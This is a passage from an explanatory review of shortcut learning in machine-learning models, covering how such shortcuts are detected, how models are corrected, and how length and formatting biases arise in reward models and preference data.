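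The maps were less successful at showing what the models used. On Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the squares with high task scores lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 points, but covering the same number with high shortcut scores raised it by 1.3 points and slightly widened the gap between groups. Covering squares can also lower accuracy simply because it makes the pictures unusual. Achara and colleagues caution that a high shortcut score doesn't establish that the model uses the region, partly because squares that both models rank unusually low also score highly. The method handles one suspected attribute at a time and needs data that is roughly balanced for that attribute. Only 26% to 53% of the pictures it selected were the same between training runs.

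### Directions and features inside a model

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for an input. A concept activation vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that represents a concept, such as a ruler in a skin photograph. To find it, a team collects pictures with and without rulers and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart using their activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

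If the classifier succeeds, information about the ruler is present. To test whether the model uses it, the team computes

sensitivity = (gradient of the output score with respect to the activations) · v.

The sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the ruler direction. In the X-ray example, the direction for the hospital's mark is (0, 1). The sensitivity is 0 for the network that computes 3a + 0b and 2 for the one that computes 3a + 2b.

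The pictures should all come from one class, as in G-AUDIT's detectability test for skin photographs. Otherwise the direction may mix rulers with signs of cancer, and a sound model would seem to rely on rulers. Noise can also tilt the direction. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative that was more reliable in earlier experiments. It uses the covariance between the activations and the ruler labels.

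Concept directions require someone to name the concept in advance. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) avoids this by using pictures from different classes that a model gives the same answer for. It trains a detector to extract the features of their activations that push the model most strongly towards that answer. If the model mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds, for example, the shared feature could be the water. The method needs no group labels, but a person who wants to judge the feature still has to work out what it represents.

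Individual neurons are also hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of them near zero for any one picture, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature values, ignoring sign).

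The second term penalises using many features at once, so each feature tends to represent something more specific. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to find and test shortcut features in skin photographs. Half of the benign lesions in the training data appeared with a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. The researchers correlated each autoencoder feature with the presence of a bandage, using 25 labelled pictures from each group. They then zeroed the 1% of features with the highest correlations, reconstructed the activations and reclassified the pictures using the unchanged final layer.

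Worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, so the model had been using information in those features. The result was almost the same (74.3%) when all the labelled pictures were benign. On Waterbirds, the same type of network improved from 67.9% to 83.3%, and an older network from 20.2% to 41.2%. But the experiment doesn't identify an exact set of shortcut features. When the researchers tested different cutoffs on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until they had removed more than 70% of the features. Removing random features for comparison would show how much the choice of features matters.

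### From counterfactual explanations to UNMASK

A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed copy of an input that gets a different answer from the model. If an image generator can turn a "malignant" prediction into "benign" by erasing a ruler, the ruler affects the prediction. This is more direct evidence than a heatmap because the edit is an intervention. But the generator may change several things at once, and a change to the lesion's border could be a good reason for a different answer. A person therefore has to compare the two pictures.

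With text, a program can check some of this automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that proposes shortcuts for a text classifier and then tests each one by editing examples. They applied it to BERT and to RoBERTa, a related language model, after training both on the MultiNLI sentence pairs. The system works in four stages:

1. A large language model reads small batches from 5,000 examples without their labels. It suggests surface patterns that the task shouldn't require, and writes each one as a short computer expression that is true or false for any text. An example is "the second sentence contains a negation word".
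2. The system repairs faulty expressions, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that predict a label. Each pattern has to pass a statistical test on one part of the data and again on a separate part.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives the associated answer more often when the pattern is present but the true label is different. For patterns that pass, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct answer. The expression confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the answer.
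4. The system measures how the edits change the classifier's output. A pattern counts as verified if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

The language model suggested 625 patterns for the sentence pairs, and ten remained after the second stage, including the known shortcuts of word overlap and negation. UNMASK verified nine of the ten on BERT and six on RoBERTa. In BERT, removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the predicted probability that the first sentence implies the second by 15.0 points. Removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points.

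Three patterns that affected BERT had little or no effect on RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data. An audit of the data alone could not have shown this difference. The statistically strongest of the ten patterns paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which made the odds of a contradiction ten times as high. UNMASK did not verify it on either model, possibly because only 27 distinct examples had usable edits. The average drop in BERT was 7.4 points, and a test with so few examples would detect a drop that large only about a third of the time.

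Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified patterns as group labels for retraining. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the best retraining method. RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

UNMASK also found patterns in CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "black" can act as shortcuts for predicting toxicity. Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, which covered six of the dataset's eight identity categories but missed "male" and "female". Retraining with these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier research had reached 70.1% with identity labels written by people. A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity found only insults, and retraining with those reached 64.8%.

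The comments also show why an expert should review the list. The pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points in one BERT model. UNMASK treats this as a shortcut, but a moderator might reasonably consider insults a core feature of toxic comments. The system's only judgement of relevance comes from the language model that suggests the patterns.

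In film reviews, UNMASK found sentiment words that strongly predicted the label, such as "terrible" and "superb". It tested 13 such patterns in two datasets and verified none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures. The test edited reviews but had to preserve their opinions, so BERT could still recognise each opinion from the remaining or replacement words. This was a useful check for false alarms, though it used one model and one training run.

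All these results depend on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. When an example contained several patterns, the system usually removed them together, so the measured effect can overstate the contribution of each. In a stricter test that targeted one pattern at a time in the comments, nine of the ten still passed on BERT. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple rule, such as a topic or a writing style.

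Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. These models score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of the listed outcome with and without the pattern.

| Part of the data | Pattern | Outcome | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
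| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |

None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The researchers did not test a reward model, so these patterns are only candidates. Some may also be a legitimate part of the task, since refusing to reveal personal information can be the right answer.

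### Why a plausible heatmap can mislead

UNMASK starts with suggestions from a language model, but a person looking at heatmaps usually has to recognise a problem by eye. A sharp outline around an object can look convincing even if it contains no information about the model, because an edge detector could produce the same outline from the image alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a trained model's weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmaps change. If the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient heatmap consists of w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights has to change the heatmap. If a method's heatmaps stay the same, the method can't show what the model learned.

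A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that these tests showed some popular methods did not depend on the model's weights or training data. One such method was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method.

But the result depends partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the original test on a new image model, and found that randomising the weights changed the heatmaps considerably. Passing the test rules out one serious fault, but it doesn't show that a person could use the method to find a shortcut.

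In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal shortcuts that users don't already know about. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. Some models learned a planted shortcut: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to other pictures and required the model's answer to change to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In the sound models used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

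When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it. They scored how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated pictures score near 0 and anything above 0.75 is high. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and three other methods scored about 0.66. But heatmaps from models that did not rely on the tag also highlighted it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hands and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. Guided backpropagation gave the strongest false alarms in all three tasks. Heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

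Concept directions gave fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested specifically for those features, and they detected the blur less reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions of a model with a shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations but had no warning about possible shortcuts gave it a 3. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept directions tended to reject the model, with a median of 2.

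Heatmaps can also miss a shortcut when it is absent from the misclassified picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of an artificial patch. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a mistake highlighted the sheep, which looks sensible, although the missing patch had caused the error. The paper's method instead traces predictions back to regions of the training pictures, where the patch is visible.

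Researchers disagree about how widely the negative results apply. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing how well types of explanation do this.

*Hide and Seek* (October 2026) tested whether explanations change as a model relies more on a planted shortcut. It scored the importance of a fixed list of real concepts, 26 for celebrity faces and 103 for everyday scenes, in models trained with four levels of the shortcut. The concepts' importance scores fell along with the models' accuracy on pictures without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. A team could take such a drop as a warning that a model has started to rely on something outside the list, but they would need other models for comparison and would still have to find out what the shortcut is.

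## Correcting a model once the shortcut is known

When tests confirm that a model relies on a shortcut, a team can rebalance or edit the data and retrain. It can also change the training loss, refit part of the network, or remove the shortcut from the network's internal features. These corrections need different labels, so the choice often depends mainly on which labels the team has or can afford.

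### Minimising the worst group's loss

Standard training minimises the average error, so the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds hardly affect the result. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises a different quantity:

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The loss measures how wrong the model is and counts confident mistakes more heavily. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

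1. Measure the loss on some examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model, counting each group's examples in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1. With η at 0.5, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. They keep shifting towards the second group until the two losses are equal.

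Resampling, by contrast, sets the weights in advance from the group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues found that it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on the sentence pairs, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. Resampling seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO can fail with large networks because they can memorise every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has little left to correct. On celebrity faces, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ordinary settings. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, raised group DRO's accuracy to 86.7%, while that of standard training fell to 37.8%.

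Small groups are the easiest for a model to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace these labels with the mistakes of a first model:

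1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with several copies of each collected example.

On the Waterbirds dataset, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the collected mistakes, compared with about 1% of the training data. If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the rare examples and makes no mistakes to collect.

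The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A tenth of the validation set (119 images) worked as well as the whole set, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

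Just Train Twice is also prone to the Whac-a-Mole dilemma that Li and colleagues described. On UrbanCars, it reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the second object.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the core feature well and still make poor use of it. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

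A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. In the X-ray example, the score was 3a + 2b, where a stood for signs of pneumonia and b for the hospital's mark. The earlier layers already supply a, so changing b's weight from 2 to 0 would be enough to remove the shortcut.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this by keeping the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and replacing the last layer with a new one, fitted on data in which all groups are the same size. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it separately on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data and averaged the results. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The figures for group DRO and Just Train Twice come from earlier papers.

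| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR came close to group DRO or beat it on three of the four tasks, while using far fewer group labels. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.2%, compared with 98.1% for standard training. Just Train Twice uses the validation labels only to choose settings, but Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a team with such labels should also train on them.

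### When the network never learned the core feature

DFR can't help if the earlier layers don't supply the core feature. If training had never produced the number a in the X-ray example, no choice of weights in the last layer could create it.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this failure in pictures that join a handwritten digit, which serves as the shortcut, to a harder image, as in the simplicity-bias experiments of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label and the other half showed a car or a truck, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle reliably. When the digit mismatched the label in just 1% of the training pictures, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digits. It also did well when the digit always matched the label but the other half showed something easier to learn, such as a coat or a dress.

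These networks started from random weights. The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably helps explain why they recognised birds even when the background always matched the label.

A network sometimes computes the core feature but loses it before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

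If no layer contains the core feature, the team has to retrain the earlier layers. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) do this for text in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* by mixing the internal features of rare examples into those of common examples with the same label. This weakens the link between the shortcut and the label inside the network. The method improved accuracy on the rare examples without reducing it on the common ones, and it worked on several types of language model.

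### Penalising or removing the shortcut

Another approach is to tell the network directly what it should not use. In 2017 Ross and colleagues introduced Right for the Right Reasons, which adds a penalty for explanations that highlight the wrong part of an input. In outline, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (importance of the pixels marked as irrelevant),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An expert has to mark the irrelevant region in each picture. This is practical for a copyright tag, but not for a camera trace that covers the whole image.

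Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a concept direction instead of a marked region. The team computes the shortcut's direction, v, from labelled examples of a single class. Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) then continues training with the objective

prediction loss + λ × (gradient of the score · v)².

The term in brackets is the sensitivity to the shortcut. In the X-ray example it is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Reducing the weight on b from 2 to 1 cuts the penalty to λ.

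Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activations instead. If x is the list of activations for a picture and v has length 1, it computes

corrected x = x − (v · (x − z)) v,

where z is the average for pictures without the shortcut. If v is exactly the direction of the hospital's mark, this gives every picture the same value of b and leaves a unchanged.

If the direction is inaccurate, however, the correction can also remove valid evidence. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), and z is zero. A picture with signs of pneumonia and no mark has activations (1, 0) and a score of 3. The correction changes its activations to (0.64, −0.48), which lowers the score to 0.96 and removes most of the evidence for pneumonia. P-ClArC also applies the same correction to every class, even if the feature is a shortcut for only one of them, whereas RR-ClArC can limit its penalty to chosen classes.

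### Asking a teacher about edited pictures

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels, but it does need a teacher who can recognise the core feature. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it with a web page on which a person could judge pairs of pictures. The procedure has four steps:

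1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to each picture that flips the model's answer.
2. The teacher decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains again on the enlarged dataset, and the team repeats the process if necessary.

Suppose a model changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the generator has made a watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling. The edited picture, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, is the kind of example the training data lacked. CFKD can therefore work even when the shortcut always matches the label, leaving the rare groups empty.

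The original version also adds pictures in which the core feature did change, and gives them the new label. Delzer and Bender leave these out because they mostly add to groups that are already large.

A team without group labels can't use worst-group accuracy to choose between models. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses feedback accuracy, the share of edited pictures in which the core feature changed. If the teacher finds that 100 of 400 edits changed the core feature and the other 300 changed only the watermark, the feedback accuracy is 25%. It should rise as the model comes to rely on the same feature as the teacher.

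### Five methods with very little data

The benchmarks above have thousands of training images, while a hospital may have a few hundred. Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under such conditions, using five datasets:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- Smiling: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the boldness of a watermark as the shortcut.
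- Blond: whether a celebrity is blond, with sex as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17: whether a tissue image shows breast cancer that has spread, with the colour cast of each hospital's images as the shortcut.
- Follicles: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

The researchers made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label 98% of the time in both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly on the shortcut feature and the other is split 98% to 2%. Each 2% group has only eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has about 1,500 images and a natural shortcut, so the researchers left its proportions unchanged.

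Before correction, the model for symmetric Camelyon17 had a validation accuracy of 99.0%. On test data its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

The next table shows average group accuracy on test data, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. A model that uses only the shortcut scores about 50% on the symmetric datasets. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
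| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
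| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine settings. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR did best, and CFKD's worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but judging them properly takes a pathologist.

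CFKD's lead is smaller when measured by worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the nine settings, worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction, 63% with CFKD and 61% with RR-ClArC. Group DRO and P-ClArC each averaged 48%, and DFR averaged 36%. Even after correction with CFKD, models misclassified about half the images in some groups, including on symmetric Smiling and symmetric Blond.

DFR did badly partly because of the experiment's design. Its developers recommend fitting the last layer on fresh data, but Delzer and Bender used images from the original training set so that every method had the same data. This gave DFR 32 images for every dataset except Follicles. The uncorrected models had usually memorised all 32, which left DFR almost no error to learn from. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the uncorrected model classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO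 may have suffered similarly, since the researchers applied it to models that had already finished training.

CFKD, however, had an advantage because the researchers had trained its teacher, a model standing in for a human expert, on balanced data that the other methods did not receive. A real expert would have had to judge four edited versions of each of the 1,000 images. This would take five hours at 4.5 seconds per judgement, the pace of people checking Waterbirds heatmaps in the SLIM study, and tissue images would probably take longer.

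Bender was also lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper on it, so an independent comparison with human teachers would be stronger evidence. The study also used only one type of network and one designated shortcut per dataset.

The small validation sets affected every method that chose its settings by average group accuracy. When a small group has two images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. Methods with many settings to tune, such as RR-ClArC, could easily produce a model that classified those images correctly by luck. On asymmetric Blond, this led the researchers to choose a version of P-ClArC that did worse on test data than others they had tried.

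### When SpRAy supplied the group labels

Teams rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine settings. The exceptions were both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17.

Even the usable labels took a lot of work because automatic clustering almost never succeeded. The researchers instead drew the clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, but on symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, and only 20% of them had the watermark that group indicated.

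Average group accuracy changed as follows.

| Dataset | Labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | True | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| | SpRAy | 52.1% | 64.2% | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | True | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| | SpRAy | 68.8% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | True | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
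| | SpRAy | 54.0% | 59.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | True | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| | SpRAy | 77.5% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | True | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| | SpRAy | 76.1% | 73.5% | 78.3% | 68.8% |

Most scores fell. RR-ClArC lost at least 11 points on symmetric Smiling and Follicles, and on Follicles it fell below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stayed the same, and it led in four of the five settings. Some scores rose, probably by chance, because scores on Squares differed by up to nine points even though the two sets of labels were almost identical.

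On symmetric Smiling, the wrong labels mainly harmed model selection. One of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores did about as well on test data as the best model trained with true labels, but the researchers chose a different one because the validation images were mislabelled.

SpRAy's failures also revealed shortcuts nobody had planned. In Camelyon17 it grouped some images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in Blond it grouped faces by background colour. A team not looking for a particular shortcut might have found these clusters useful.

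### Separating the shortcut during training

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested methods that keep the shortcut apart from the core feature while the network trains. The network produces two short lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. It predicts the diagnosis from z₁ and the shortcut from z₂, and training minimises

average prediction loss + λ × dependence(z₁, z₂).

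The second term penalises any statistical link between the lists, so z₁ should contain little information about the shortcut. The researchers compared several measures of dependence, including distance correlation and mutual information. They also tested adversarial training, in which the network learns features that a second classifier can't use to predict the shortcut. All these methods need a shortcut label for every training image.

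The tasks were to classify handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut; detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut; and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The researchers then tested the models on data where the link between shortcut and label was reversed. The first three columns of results in the table show AUC on that test. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from z₁ on balanced X-rays, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

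| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans | Sex recovered from z₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Resampling to equal groups | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

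Resampling alone produced almost all the improvement on the X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, much less than the variation between training runs, although it removed more information about sex from z₁. The combination had a clearer advantage on the eye scans. It also took about 3 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information.

The strength of the shortcut mattered too. On the digits, no method helped much when the link in training was 85% or weaker.

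Müller and Berens did not test CFKD or ClArC, so their results don't show whether disentanglement is better than either. But they drew their datasets from collections of roughly 40,000 to 100,000 training images, so even a 5% share of rare cases could contain many different examples. Delzer and Bender had eight images in each small group. Resampling can only repeat those eight, while CFKD's edited pictures add variety.

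### Choosing a method

The number of labelled images can change which method works best. On the skin photographs with coloured bandages, Ahsan and colleagues compared DFR against muting shortcut features in a sparse autoencoder. With 25 labelled images per group, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%, while DFR lowered it to 20.6%. With 200 per group, muting reached 74.8% and DFR 73.0%. On an older network, DFR overtook muting once there were 100 labelled images per group.

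The following table is a guide to what to try first, based on the evidence above.

| What the team has | Method to try first | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group labels for all the training data | Balancing the groups, then group DRO | The network memorises the small groups |
| A separate set with 100 or more labelled examples per group | DFR | The network never learned the core feature |
| About 25 labelled examples per group | Muting sparse-autoencoder features | Results vary between types of network |
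| Shortcut labels within one class only | Muting or P-ClArC | The correction also removes part of the core feature |
| Irrelevant regions marked in each picture | A penalty on explanations | The shortcut overlaps with the object |
| About 100 labelled validation examples in total | Just Train Twice | The first model's mistakes don't come from the shortcut |
| No group labels, but an expert and a good image generator | CFKD | Nobody notices that the edited pictures are faulty |

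If the shortcut matches the label in every available example, group DRO and Just Train Twice have no exceptions to emphasise. The team then has to collect exceptions or create them, by hand or with CFKD.

A team with a limited labelling budget should reserve part of it for validation. With 50 validation images in each group, one image changes the average group accuracy by 0.5 percentage points instead of 12.5, so a lucky guess is much less likely to decide which model the team keeps.

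## Shortcuts in language models and preference data

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer to use as a label, so developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers. Any feature that raters tend to favour, such as length, can then become a shortcut for quality.

### How preferences become a reward

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, describe the usual process, which begins with a model that has already learned to predict text:

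1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores.

In the second stage, the reward model usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. For a request x with a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, this is

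loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.62 gives the higher-scoring answer a 65% chance.

Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons. A reward model that only counts words can score every longer answer 0.62 higher than the shorter one. It then predicts 65% of choices correctly, and its average loss is 0.647, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The loss alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to judge quality or only length.

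The third stage can turn a modest habit into a near-certainty. Training maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. Suppose a long and a short answer are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the long one scores 0.62 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of nearly 500, and the language model would choose it over the short one 99.8% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this solution but moves the language model towards it.

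Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is also prone to shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs of answers written by two different language models. For some pairs of models, the difference in answer length was a trivial shortcut. Formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, also made two models' answers to school mathematics problems easy to tell apart.

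### What raters and reward models favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this dataset and three chatbots acting as judges. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. The models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. But people also liked the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. A model's strong preference for a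 feature is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut, and developers need human judgements of the same pairs for comparison.

Length bias no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, on correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. They used a language model to lengthen the correct answers from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was long and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

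All five models also favoured a confident tone. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If both versions of an answer were wrong, the models usually scored the one without the hedge higher.

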